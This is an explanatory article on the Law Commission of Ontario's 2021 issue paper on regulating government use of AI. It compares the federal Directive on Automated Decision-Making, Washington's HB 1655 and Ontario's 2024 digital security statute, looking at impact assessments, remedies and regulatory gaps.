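# The Law Commission of Ontario's 2021 issue paper "Regulating AI: Critical Issues and Choices"

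## What is the issue paper, and what problem did it address?

*Regulating AI: Critical Issues and Choices* is an issue paper about how Canadian governments should regulate their own use of artificial intelligence (AI). The Law Commission of Ontario, an independent body that studies the law and recommends reforms, released it on 14 April 2021. Nye Thomas, the Commission's executive director, wrote it with Susie Lindsay, one of its lawyers, and Erin Chochla, a student scholar. They concluded that Canadian law was not ready for these systems and that only comprehensive law reform, not individual lawsuits or voluntary ethics codes, could make it ready. A week after the paper's release, the European Commission published its proposal for what became the EU's AI Act (Mondaq, *Deep Learning AI Regulation Comes Into Focus Two Part Series*, 2021). The paper's European material predates that proposal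 and comes mostly from a set of ethics guidelines and a 2020 White Paper.

### The Commission and its series of papers

Ontario had a law reform commission established by statute from 1964 until its abolition in 1996. The current Law Commission of Ontario was created in 2007 under an agreement among its founding partners, who included the provincial Ministry of the Attorney General, the deans of Ontario's law schools and the lawyers' regulator. *Regulating AI* is not binding. In an account of its origins, the Commission concedes that law reform bodies lack the authority of a legislature or a court, and says it hopes to earn "moral" authority through good work.

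In 2021 the Commission's money came from the Law Foundation of Ontario, the Law Society of Ontario, York University and York's Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, where the Commission has its offices. The ministry had helped pay for the first five years but was no longer listed as a funder. The Commission chooses its own conclusions, but it is still close to the people in government it hopes to persuade. Its past and current board members include deputy attorneys general, according to the Law Commission of Ontario's *Our Team* (2025).

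An issue paper usually comes early in a law reform project. It sets out the questions, compares the options and invites comment. *Regulating AI* does all of this, and the Law Commission meant it partly as a primer for officials, lawyers, IT staff and community groups new to the subject. It also goes beyond a typical issue paper by making firm recommendations to the governments of Canada and Ontario.

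The Commission planned four papers on AI in the justice system. The first, on American criminal courts, appeared in October 2020, and *Regulating AI* was the second. The third, a case study of DNA software in Canadian criminal trials, appeared in June 2021. The fourth, on civil and administrative decisions, was published in 2022 as *Accountable AI*, with 19 recommendations. The delay matters because *Regulating AI* repeatedly leaves hard questions about existing Ontario law, such as how a person would litigate a biased decision, to that last study.

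### Some terms

AI is a loose term for software that does things people normally need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face or predicting who will miss a court date, often by finding patterns in past data. Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of a computer system to make a decision, or to assist or replace part of a human decision-maker's judgement. A program that rejects a benefits claim on its own is ADM. A risk score that a judge reads before deciding on bail is also ADM, even though the judge makes the final decision.

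Two bodies of Canadian law apply to any such government decision. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution, protects individual rights, including liberty and equality, against the state. Administrative law, which governs decisions by officials and tribunals, imposes a duty of procedural fairness. This duty entitles people to notice of a decision that affects them, a chance to be heard, and reasons. The extent of these protections depends on the stakes, so a person facing deportation can expect far more than one applying for a parking permit.

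The paper also uses two distinctions. The first is between hard law, which is binding and enforceable, like a statute, and soft law, which consists of guidance, standards and ethical principles. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, a columnist for the Canadian legal magazine Slaw summarized soft law as "this is what you should do" and asked what happens when a government is not inclined to be ethical. The second distinction is between horizontal rules, which apply to every government use of AI, and vertical rules, which apply to one field. A change to the law of evidence to deal with DNA software would be vertical.

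### The problem as the Commission saw it

By 2021, governments in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand were using AI and automated decision-making (ADM) in decisions that seriously affected people. Thomas and colleagues list systems that award or rank claims for public benefits, estimate the risk of child abuse or neglect, sort immigration cases, forecast where crime will happen and inform bail decisions. Their only hard figure for the scale of this use comes from a joint Stanford and New York University study of 142 major US federal departments and agencies. *Government by Algorithm* (2020) found that 45% had experimented with AI and machine learning. That figure counts any experimentation, and the uses ranged from fraud enforcement to sorting consumer complaints and weather data. It is therefore good evidence that the technology had spread widely through one government,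 but much weaker evidence of how often it shaped decisions about particular people.

Canada had no figure because nobody kept a central list of systems. People learned of them through freedom of information requests, press reports or a close reading of procurement websites. *Harnessing the Power of AI Technology*, by law professors Silver and Christian (2020), gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition tool. Canadians learned only from the press that several police forces, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, were using it.

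In interviews after the release, Thomas argued for acting early. He said in Law360 Canada's *Report calls for proactive regulation to address government AI accountability gap* (2021) that Canada had not developed these technologies extensively and could learn from other countries' good and bad experiences before it did. He also said that, without mandatory disclosure, "we actually don't know" who was developing such systems in Canada or for what purpose. These statements are in tension, because if nobody knows what systems Canadian governments are using, nobody can be confident that they are using few. The case for regulation holds either way, but if use was already widespread, regulators would have been catching up with existing systems more than preventing problems.

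The absence of provincial rules alarmed the Commission most. The federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, bound most federal departments, but neither Ontario nor any other province had an equivalent. Thomas and colleagues call this an "extraordinary regulatory gap". The gap was so large because, under Canada's division of powers, provinces, cities and local agencies run the schools, hospitals, child welfare services and much of the policing. The most consequential uses of AI would therefore fall largely outside the country's only dedicated rules.

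The Charter, human rights statutes and the duty of procedural fairness already applied to provincial governments, whether or not they used a computer. But the law lacked rules written for AI systems, which would require a public body to disclose a tool, test it and assess its effects before anyone was harmed. Under the general law, an injured person could sue afterwards, if they found out that software was involved. Ontario's public service introduced an AI strategy in November 2024, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

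### Lessons from American courts and Ontario officials

The Commission was confident that problems would arise, largely because of its own 2020 study of pretrial risk assessments, *The Rise and Fall of Algorithms in American Criminal Justice*. American courts use these tools to help decide whether to release an accused person before trial. A typical tool uses data such as arrests, convictions, education and employment to score the risk that the accused will reoffend or fail to appear. A separate framework, sometimes called a release matrix, then turns the score into a recommendation about release, conditions or detention. Many reformers first welcomed the tools as a remedy for racist decisions by judges. Within a few years the tools had lost much of that support, and the Pretrial Justice Institute, an American reform group, declared that they could no longer be part of the solution.

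Arrest and conviction records reflect where police patrol and whom they stop, as well as who commits crimes, and a tool trained on those records reproduces these policing patterns. Silver and Christian explain that leaving race out of the inputs does not fix this, because arrests and criminal records correlate with race. In Broward County, Florida, a risk assessment tool was unreliable and tended to wrongly flag Black defendants as future criminals.

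After a risk score is calculated, someone must still decide where "medium" risk ends and "high" risk begins. That is a choice about how much risk a society will accept, but in court it looks like a statistical result. The criminologist Kelly Hannah-Moffat, whom Silver and Christian cite, observed that lawyers and probation officers misread a high score as meaning that the individual was likely to offend, when it meant only that the person shared characteristics with a group that scored high. Automation bias, the tendency to trust whatever a machine produces, makes this error harder to catch.

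The Commission thought the courts could not resolve the problem case by case, and its main example was *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin decision. A trial judge had relied in part on a proprietary tool named COMPAS in sentencing Loomis to six years in prison, and the state's Supreme Court refused to order disclosure of how the tool worked. Even with disclosure, Loomis would have had to examine whether the historical data were biased, whether the tool weighted its factors properly and which communities its errors harmed. Few defendants can pay for that analysis, least of all those on legal aid. Silver and Christian doubt that a Canadian court would allow the same secrecy, because they read a 2005 Supreme Court of Canada decision, *May v. Ferndale Institution*, as giving offenders access to proprietary software information relevant to a Charter challenge. If they are right, Canadian defendants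 could get that information but would still have to pay for expert evidence.

Thomas and colleagues apply these lessons from criminal courts to government decisions in general. This is easy to justify for a child protection score, which may also learn from records of whom officials chose to investigate. It is less convincing for a calculator that applies fixed benefit rules, which can be wrong but has no training data from which to inherit bias.

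The Commission also drew on four workshops it ran in late 2020 with the Ontario Digital Service, the part of the provincial government that helps ministries develop AI. Lawyers, policy staff, operational managers and technologists worked through a hypothetical system for deciding who qualifies for social benefits, from design through implementation and evaluation to a legal challenge. The Commission set out eight themes in the resulting report, *Legal Issues and Government AI Development* (2021). According to Law Times' *Law Commission of Ontario releases report on AI and automated decision-making systems*, they included clear legal rules, rules sensitive to context, a wide range of expertise throughout a system's life, better disclosure and early public consultation.

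The officials spoke frankly about competing pressures, ambitious timelines, imperfect data, outdated regulations and unclear legal rules. Thomas and colleagues concluded from this that regulation would be hard but feasible, and that many of the people who would have to apply it wanted to do it properly. The Law Commission of Ontario lists provincial ministries, the federal government, the City of London in Ontario and its own advisers among the participants, but nobody who lived on social benefits.

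### The limits the paper set itself

*Regulating AI* covers government use of AI, not private use, and deals only with horizontal rules, which apply across fields rather than to one. It says that AI in criminal trials would need changes to the law of evidence and criminal procedure, but it does not try to draft them. This is a sensible way to keep a first paper short, though it leaves criminal justice, the source of most of the alarming examples, for other work.

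The federal Directive had effectively been in force only since 1 April 2020, so there was almost no Canadian practice or case law by which to judge it. The paper's praise and criticism mostly concern the Directive's design, not its results.

"Regulating AI" uses "AI" and "ADM" for a broad range of technologies and acknowledges that these may raise different concerns in practice. The Slaw columnist remarked that the two terms seem largely interchangeable in the report, and noted that regulations, unlike definitions of AI, have to be precise to be enforceable. Broad terms are defensible where the type of technology matters little. For example, someone wrongly refused a benefit needs an explanation and an appeal whether a neural network or a simple formula produced the refusal. Broad terms are harder to defend for bias testing, because what there is to test depends largely on the kind of system.

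### Public participation, and the nine elements

In the Commission's paper, Thomas and colleagues make public participation the starting point for both regulating and developing AI systems, with input before, during and after. One reason is that Indigenous, racialized and other marginalized communities may be better placed than academics or regulators to see what a system will do to them. Their other reason is public trust. New York City's task force on automated decisions met fierce criticism in 2019, much of it about the lack of community input. Ontario had seen similar anger over carding, the police practice of stopping people and recording their details, and over Sidewalk Labs' plans for a data-driven district in Toronto.

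These episodes show that exclusion breeds distrust, but not that consultation produces better rules. *Regulating AI* says little about who should run consultations, who should pay for them or what happens when the public says no. The last omission is the most serious. Silver and Christian, writing about the 2020 study, objected that inviting the public into the "design, development and deployment" of these tools takes their use for granted. *Regulating AI* repeats the phrase. It does ask governments to consider banning some technologies outright, which partly meets the objection, but it treats a ban as an exception within a regime built to manage use.

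That regime has nine elements:

1. Baseline requirements for every government AI or ADM system, whatever its risk.
2. Transparency about which systems exist and about the data, tools and processes behind them.
3. Mandatory AI registers, which are public lists of the systems a government uses.
4. Mandatory, detailed and public impact assessments.
5. Explicit compliance with the Charter and human rights legislation.
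6. Data standards.
7. Meaningful remedies.
8. Mandatory audits and evaluations.
9. Independent oversight, both of single systems and of government use as a whole.

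## How does the federal Directive work, and what did the Commission find missing?

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making as binding instructions to federal departments. It took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply (Fekete and Ip, *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2019). The Directive is an internal rule and gives nobody outside government a right to sue. Thomas and colleagues still rated it above many foreign alternatives and recommended it as the starting point for provincial rules.

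The Directive has changed since the issue paper came out in 2021. Officials reviewed it in 2020–21, 2021–22 and 2022–23, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The third review led to the largest changes. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, dates them to 25 April 2023 in its entry *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*. The fourth review began in summer 2024 and led to further amendments in June 2025.

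### From questionnaire to safeguards

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), in the version in force when the Commission's paper appeared, defines an automated decision system as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers". This includes both simple rule-based programs and neural nets. The Directive applies when a department uses such a system for an administrative decision about a client. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests.

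Before a system goes into use, the senior official responsible for the program, usually an assistant deputy minister, must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a questionnaire that had about 60 questions in 2021. Thomas and colleagues list some of them: whether the clients are particularly vulnerable, whether the algorithm is a trade secret, how long the effects last, who collected the data and whether the system can produce reasons for its decisions. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four impact levels. Level I decisions have little or no effect, and any effect is brief and reversible. Level IV decisions have very high impacts that are often irreversible. The level determines which safeguards apply.

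| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | As Level II | Two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | The same, plus a published account of how the system works, its training data and any audit results | As Level III |
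| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Explanation with each refusal of a benefit or service, or other regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human role | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
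| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The Commission misread one row of the Directive's table. It wrote that departments had to post a notice at every impact level, but they had no such duty at Level I.

Other duties apply at every level. A department must test its data for unintended bias before launch, monitor the results, check that its data are accurate and up to date, consult its lawyers from the concept stage, and tell people how to challenge a decision. If it buys proprietary software, it must keep the right to inspect and test it. The Commission praised these baseline duties but wanted some to be clearer.

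Officials found similar weaknesses. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies pointed out that the Directive required a "meaningful explanation" without defining one, and that departments had to test data for bias but not the model built on it. They also warned that automation bias could weaken the human check at Levels III and IV.

The 2023 amendments dealt with the first two points. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* now specifies what an explanation must cover and extends bias testing to the model. Departments must also publish each peer review, or a summary of it, before the system goes into production. However, the Directive may lose a baseline duty that the Commission had welcomed, the release of custom source code owned by the government. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed dropping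 this duty, arguing that no other federal source code had to be released.

### Why four levels, and on what conditions

In February 2020 the European Commission proposed, in a White Paper, new binding rules only for "high-risk" AI. A system would qualify only if significant risks were likely both in its sector and from its particular use. All other systems would have had only a voluntary label. Thomas and colleagues reject this split and call its criteria "extremely vague". They cite the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy authority, who thought the approach too narrow to protect fundamental rights. Other critics asked who would decide that a risk was low, and what would protect people when a system didn't fit clearly into either category.

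A graduated scale also suits Canadian administrative law, in which the duty of procedural fairness increases gradually with the stakes. But the number of levels probably matters less for protecting people than what the lowest one requires. The White Paper would have added no legal duties for systems outside its high-risk class, while a Level I system in Canada still needs an assessment, bias testing and monitoring. Washington State's House Bill 1655, which the Commission admired, would have gone further by setting detailed minimum standards for every government system regardless of risk.

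The Commission accepted risk-based rules on condition that they included more than two risk levels, minimum duties and public accountability for the risk rating. It worried that a government might understate a system's risk, deliberately or not, and so avoid the stricter safeguards. It also wanted the federal government to answer publicly for any later change to the risk levels or the scoring.

The scoring rules show that this concern was justified. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's October 2025 guidance, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire now has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. A risk score of up to 25% means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III and anything higher Level IV. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, officials deduct 15% from its risk score. With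 that deduction, a project at 55% would drop to about 47%, from Level III to Level II, and the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision.

Because of how the questions are weighted, severe consequences alone do not put a system in the upper half of the scale. Questions about the system's impact carry at most 52 points, and the question about the type of decision carries 8. A system with all 60 of those points and none elsewhere would score 36%, which is Level II, although any real system would also score some points for its data and algorithm. The guidance also tells officials who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to a risk question lowers the rating. A second assessment just before launch should leave fewer unknowns, but the department that wants the system still fills in the form.

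Publication is the main defence against a rating that is too low. The 2021 text required departments to release the results but set no clear deadline. The 2023 amendments required release before a system went into production. Compliance started slowly. Bitar and colleagues report that, at the time of the third review, departments had published only five AIAs since April 2019. They suggest that the exemption for older systems, the pandemic and a lack of awareness of the rules kept the number low. The count predates the 2023 amendments, so it is weak evidence about compliance since then.

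Officials were still concerned about compliance in 2024. That year, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that a senior official approve every AIA and that departments file a signed compliance summary before launch. The 2025 guidance includes the approval requirement. The Secretariat also consulted on the proposed changes to the questionnaire, which provides some of the accountability that the Commission wanted for changes to the scoring.

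### What counts as an automated decision?

New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force, which reported in November 2019, never agreed on what it was supposed to examine. According to Thomas and colleagues, some members wanted a broad definition so that no relevant tool would escape assessment. Others feared that a broad definition would include internet searches and spreadsheets, distract from the tools the law was meant to cover, and make the recommendations impossible to carry out. Members even disagreed about whether to count the actuarial risk assessments that the city already used. The task force did not settle on a definition and instead proposed a framework for sorting systems by their characteristics.

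Other bodies also struggled to define AI. A European expert group took six pages, and several American and Ontario instruments did not define it at all. The Canadian definition avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on what a system does for a decision-maker rather than on how closely the software resembles human intelligence. But it does not settle how much a program must contribute to a decision before it counts as assisting an official's judgement.

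Federal officials gave the Commission a list of seven functions to help with that question, running from the least involved to the most:

1. Presenting relevant information to the decision-maker.
2. Alerting the decision-maker to unusual conditions.
3. Presenting information from other sources, known as data matching.
4. Producing assessments, such as scores, predictions or classifications.
5. Recommending one or more options.
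6. Making partial or intermediate decisions.
7. Making the final decision.

The Commission thought the last three were decisions in any common-sense meaning of the word, but that the first two might not be on their own. It concentrated on data matching and scoring, which sound harmless but include some of the most disputed government systems. Its examples were SyRI, a fraud detection system; PredPol, a predictive policing tool; the COMPAS risk assessment; and a tool that scores families for child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. An official makes the final decision in many such cases, but the score may determine whom the official looks at and how closely. The Commission therefore insisted that any definition include these tools.

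The Commission considered the objections that a broad definition catches too much and soon goes out of date. It replied that lawmakers often have to define fast-moving technologies, and that the risks were "real, but not insurmountable". This is more an expression of confidence than an argument, but the Directive's later history offers better support for the Commission's position. The 2023 text kept the 2019 definition, and officials now apply it to generative AI, so it has not dated quickly. A broad definition is also less burdensome when minor systems fall into Level I, which carries few duties.

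The Directive's 2021 text covered systems "used to recommend or make" a decision, which left some doubt about whether it covered scores. Since April 2023 it has covered systems used to make a decision "or a related assessment about a client". The June 2025 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts scores, data matching and estimates of the probability of fraud within scope. These changes fully address the Commission's criticism. The guide also includes summaries and other information that a system generates for an officer during the decision-making process, which is more than the Commission had insisted on.

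The same guide excludes spam filters, cost calculations based on published formulas and programs that apply clear statutory rules, such as a minimum age. This solves the spreadsheet problem. However, a programmer can encode a clear rule wrongly and deny a benefit to everyone the rule affects, and a department that classed the program as a calculator would not have to assess it. The Commission also quotes the law professor Teresa Scassa, who made the broader point, which still holds, that the Directive does not govern the many government actions that affect people's lives but do not formally qualify as decisions.

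### What the Directive leaves out

Thomas and colleagues identified several exclusions they thought could become very significant. The exclusion of internal services was the easiest to fix. Because the 2021 text applied only to services for clients outside government, a department could use software to screen job applicants or assess its own staff without following the Directive. Bitar and colleagues reported that news of AI in federal hiring had strengthened calls for change. The 2023 amendments removed the restriction, and the current guide lists an AI résumé-screening tool as an example of a system the Directive covers.

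The Directive still does not cover national security systems. In its June 2025 guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks departments to follow as many of the requirements as they can without harming security, and notes that in some cases they can complete and publish an AIA. Because this is only a request, the criticism still applies. The Directive also excludes decisions that are not "about a client". A model that helped a department decide where to close offices could affect thousands of people, but it would not need an AIA because it is a policy tool. The Secretariat encourages voluntary compliance for such systems too.

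The Commission was more tentative about criminal justice, and its paper is not quite consistent. It warned in the main text that the federal government could apparently adopt predictive policing, facial recognition and automated bail or sentencing assessments without complying with the Directive, but acknowledged in an endnote that the Directive might cover some policing by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and some decisions about prisons and parole. The guide now fits the endnote better, since it treats the launch of an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, and facial recognition that singles people out for extra scrutiny as an activity in scope. The Directive does not govern how a judge uses a risk score, because a court is not a federal department.

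The Commission also asked governments to consider banning some technologies, as San Francisco and Boston had done with city agencies' use of facial recognition. In 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed adding a list of unacceptable uses to a separate directive on digital services. The list included police action against individuals based only on a predicted crime score. The Secretariat also proposed ending an exemption the Commission had noted, which covered Agents of Parliament such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The June 2025 guide does not list Agents of Parliament among the excluded bodies.

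That guide does name an exclusion missing from the Commission's list, the Canada Revenue Agency, whose own statute puts it outside the Directive. The agency collects taxes and pays benefits to millions of households, so its exclusion leaves a substantial gap in rules about decisions that affect people's money.

The Directive applies to systems that departments developed or procured after 1 April 2020. The Commission wrongly wrote that the Directive covered only systems "in production" when the Directive came into effect. Read literally, that would cover old systems and exclude every new one. The clause the Commission quotes contains no date and distinguishes systems in real use from those in test environments. The Commission also wrote that the Directive "effectively" came into force in April 2020, which is fair because compliance was not compulsory before then and earlier systems were exempt.

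The exemption for older systems was a gap, and officials have narrowed it. Under the current guide, a department that significantly modifies an old system must treat it as new. A pilot also counts as production if its results affect real clients, so the Directive applies to it.

### Five additions to the impact assessment

Thomas and colleagues wanted every impact assessment to include five more things:

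1. A clear description of the system's purpose, including how it serves the objectives of the relevant statute.
2. Assurances that it complies with the Charter and human rights law, with a description of its possible effects on those rights and on privacy.
3. A clear description of how a person can challenge or appeal a decision.
4. Assurances of good practice in collecting, keeping, managing and testing data.
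5. Assurances of public participation in design, development and evaluation.

The current questionnaire meets the first and fourth requests best. Following the third review, it asks departments why they want to automate a decision and what benefits they expect. It also asks whether the project needs new legal authority, which is close to the link with statutory objectives that the Commission wanted. Questions about data now carry up to 55 risk points, more than those on any other subject, and the 2023 amendments added duties on how departments trace, protect, keep and dispose of data.

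The second and third gaps have been partly addressed. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire now includes detailed questions on rights, equality, dignity and privacy, but having departments describe effects is weaker than having them assure compliance. The questionnaire already covered recourse in 2021. Since 2023, departments have also had to include the relevant recourse options in the explanation of a decision, where a person who has just lost a benefit is most likely to see them.

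Public participation, which the Commission treated as the starting point of regulation, has fared worst and is optional in the scoring. The form has four questions about whom the department consulted, at what stage and how it will deal with concerns, but they carry only 10 of the 75 mitigation points. A department that consulted nobody could still earn the other 65, or 87%, and qualify for the full deduction from its risk score.

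### One fraud score, two governments

Suppose a federal department that pays employment insurance bought software in late 2020 to score each claim for likelihood of fraud. Staff investigate claims with high scores and may stop payment. In 2021, an official reluctant to apply the Directive could have argued that the score neither made nor recommended a decision. The Directive's 2023 wording and the current guide rule out that argument.

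The department's clients have lost their jobs, a stopped payment can leave them unable to pay rent, and the vendor treats the algorithm as a trade secret. Suppose the department completes an AIA and the result is Level III. Under the 2021 rules, it must have at least one expert review the system, tell claimants it is using the software, and publish an account of how the software works and what data trained it. It must also train its staff, get the deputy head's approval and have a human make the final decision. A claimant who loses the benefit receives an explanation and can find out how to challenge the decision. At Level II, the published account, the deputy head's approval and the human decision would not be required.

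Even at Level III, the duty to explain arises only when a department refuses a benefit or takes other regulatory action. Someone whom the software flags, and whom investigators clear after several weeks, may never learn that a score prompted the investigation.

If an Ontario municipality that delivers social assistance had bought the same software in 2021, it would not have had to assess the tool, warn anyone about it, seek an expert's opinion or keep a person in charge of the result. The general law would still have applied, but a claimant would first have had to discover that the score existed. Thomas and colleagues urged provinces, municipalities and other public bodies to write their own rules, because hundreds or even thousands of institutions were in the same position. Later amendments to the Directive could not help this claimant, because the Treasury Board has no authority over municipalities.

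## Why did the Commission want legislation and remedies, and what has Ontario enacted?

In 2021, governments worried about their own use of AI usually published ethical principles. By April 2020, AlgorithmWatch, a German NGO, had catalogued more than 160 frameworks and guidelines, at least six of them Canadian. Thomas and colleagues wanted Ontario to pass a statute instead, with remedies for people harmed by automated decisions. Ontario passed a statute in November 2024, but it leaves almost every duty concerning AI to regulations, and by summer 2026 the province had made no AI regulations.

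### The case for guidelines, and the reply

People who favour guidelines argue that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules, which may be useless or even harmful by the time they take effect. They also think it is too early for AI-specific law and fear that strict rules would discourage investment and innovation. Many governments and industry groups therefore preferred voluntary standards led by industry and urged regulators to be cautious about new laws. Thomas and colleagues add another motive, the wish to avoid regulation.

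The European Commission's expert group on AI wrote some of the most sophisticated guidelines. They set seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, non-discrimination and accountability. One item on the accompanying checklist is whether developers consulted the affected communities about the right definition of fairness. But organizations may use whichever parts of the checklist they like.

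The Commission objected that such guidelines are vague, voluntary and unenforceable. A guideline may require an AI system to be lawful without naming the laws that apply, and if a government ignores it, the person harmed usually has no remedy. Thomas and colleagues also claim that the American experience with bail and sentencing tools refutes the idea that guidelines are enough. This overstates the evidence. The American record shows that the tools could do harm and that defendants struggled to challenge them, but it includes no comparison between places that relied on guidelines and places that had binding rules.

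A better argument for legislation is that someone whom the state refuses social assistance cannot go elsewhere, as a company's customer could, so her protection should not depend on officials' goodwill. The fear of deterring investment matters most for rules on private firms. The claim that it was too early to legislate is stronger, since Canada had only a year of real experience with the federal Directive. But duties to give notice, reasons and an appeal predate computers, so a legislature can settle them early and leave technical matters, such as how to test a model, to instruments that are easier to change.

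The Directive falls between a guideline and a statute. It binds departments but, as Teresa Scassa pointed out, directives "do not create actionable rights for individuals or organizations." A department that skips its impact assessment answers only to the Treasury Board, although the person it refused can still ask a court to review the decision for procedural fairness. The Treasury Board can also rewrite the Directive without the vote in Parliament that changing a statute would require.

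### The mixed model

The Commission still saw a use for guidelines. Its "mixed model" puts a statute at the base and adds directives, standards and guidance to it. The Commission had sketched a "cascading" version for criminal justice in 2020, and the 2021 paper extends it to government as a whole, in three tiers:

1. General legislation or regulations for all government AI, covering definitions, disclosure, impact assessments, non-discrimination, procedural fairness, remedies, privacy and audits.
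2. Dedicated instruments for particular fields, such as a ministry's directive on how staff may use a tool, a court's practice direction or new rules of evidence.
3. Standards, directives or best practices on public participation, procurement, data and auditing.

For a tool that scores families for child protection workers, for example, the statute would require an impact assessment and give parents a way to challenge a decision. A regulation for children's aid societies could specify when a worker may rely on the score, and a data standard could set out how to check old case files for bias. If the technology changed, officials could revise the data standard without amending the statute. The Commission gave priority to data standards because it thought poor data lay behind most public controversies about these systems.

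Oddly, the framework puts public participation, which the Commission called the starting point of regulation, only in the third tier, where it might be no more than a best practice. Thomas and colleagues offered the framework as a "very preliminary" outline for discussion, so they may not have meant much by the placement.

### The Washington bill

The Commission preferred Washington State's House Bill 1655 as the model for the statute. The bill would have forbidden public agencies to develop, buy or use a system that discriminates, or to let software make the final decision on anyone's legal rights, duties or privileges. The Canadian Directive permits such final decisions by software at Levels I and II. Under the bill, the state's Chief Privacy Officer, who is outside the agency seeking the system, would have reviewed and approved each one.

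Its remedies went furthest. Anyone could have appealed a decision that software made or informed, and a human could have reversed it. If the decision affected a legal right, duty or privilege, the agency would have had to suspend it immediately. A person injured by a "material violation" could have sued the agency for an injunction, a declaration, an order to perform its duty or the return of a lost benefit.

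Under such a law, an Ontario claimant whose municipality stopped her social assistance because of a fraud score could have had the payments restored while a human reviewed her case. If she couldn't pay her rent, that would help her more than winning a year later. But the suspension rule is the hardest part of the bill to defend because, read literally, it would suspend an order closing an unsafe daycare if software had informed the inspectors' decision. A Canadian version would need an exception for public safety.

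The bill lapsed with Washington's 2019–20 legislature, before the Commission's paper appeared. No agency ever operated under its rules, so nobody knows how many people would have appealed, what the appeals would have cost or whether agencies would have abandoned useful tools. This does not weaken the reasons for wanting an appeal or a right to sue, but the Commission should have made it clearer that it preferred an untested bill to a Directive that had been in use for a year.

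### Why lawsuits are not enough

The Commission wanted people to be able to sue, but argued that "regulation by litigation" would fail because courts, though necessary for individual cases, cannot fix systemic problems. Few claimants can pay for the expert evidence that *Loomis* would have required, and winning may correct only the claimant's own case. Thomas and colleagues also quote a New Zealand Law Foundation report on individuals' lack of a "wide-angle" view. When a department refuses a claimant, for example, she cannot see whether its software refuses people from her neighbourhood twice as often as others.

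Litigation has sometimes stopped an entire system. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the law behind SyRI, the fraud detection system the Commission cites, violated the right to private life. Civil society groups brought that case and relied on a binding human rights treaty. The ruling is evidence that courts can do more than the Commission acknowledged when well-organized claimants can invoke binding law.

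A statute would also make individual lawsuits easier to win, because proving that an agency never carried out a required assessment costs far less than proving that its model is biased. Thomas and colleagues found few laws or guidelines anywhere that set out explicit remedies. Without an explicit remedy, a Canadian has to fit the complaint into an ordinary civil claim, judicial review or human rights law.

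### What Ontario's statute requires

Ontario enacted the *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (EDSTA). It could apply to many of the institutions that worried the Commission, because its definition of a public sector entity includes provincial and municipal institutions, children's aid societies and school boards. Its definition of AI covers systems that generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, so using a fraud-scoring system or a publicly available chatbot would qualify. However, systems must "infer" their outputs from their inputs, which may exclude some rule-based programs that the federal definition covers, although a regulation could add them.

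Section 5 would require a public body to inform the public about its use of AI, adopt an accountability framework, manage risks and obey any prohibitions. Section 6 would require it to disclose information and have a person oversee the system. However, both sections apply only to the bodies and circumstances named in a regulation, so they bind no one until the provincial cabinet uses its power under section 7 to name at least one body. Section 8 lets the minister set technical standards.

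If cabinet used all of these powers, Ontario would have much of what the Commission wanted. But EDSTA's provisions on AI do not mention appeals, bias testing, the Charter, human rights or an independent overseer. The nearest thing to a remedy is a power to require public bodies to explain how people can inquire about their use of AI.

The general provisions weaken the Act further. Under section 12, EDSTA creates no private law duty of care on which a person could base a negligence claim. Under section 13, a decision remains valid even if the public body broke the Act in making it. Neither section prevents a Charter challenge, a human rights complaint or judicial review on other grounds. Under section 14, any other Act or regulation prevails over EDSTA in a conflict. This protects the Human Rights Code, but a regulation under an unrelated statute could also override EDSTA's rules on AI.

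| | House Bill 1655 | Federal Directive | EDSTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | State bill that never passed | Binding instruction within government | Provincial statute |
| Source of AI duties | The bill, plus rules meeting its minimum standards | The Directive itself | Regulations not yet made |
| Challenging a decision | Appeal, with possible reversal by a human | Department must explain existing options | No new right |
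| Suing over a breach | Yes, for a material violation that causes injury | No | No new duty of care |
| Decision during a challenge | Suspended if it affects legal rights | No special rule | No special rule |

All of these sections are law, since the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16 into force on 29 January 2025. The province made two regulations under the Act on 23 March 2026, one on cyber security and one on children's digital information. The law firm Hicks Morley's *Human Resources Legislative Update* (2026) noted that neither dealt with AI. The Government of Ontario's explanatory page, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, still lists only those two regulations. In September 2026 the OECD's policy database entry, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), still described the AI part as a foundation with powers to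 make regulations.

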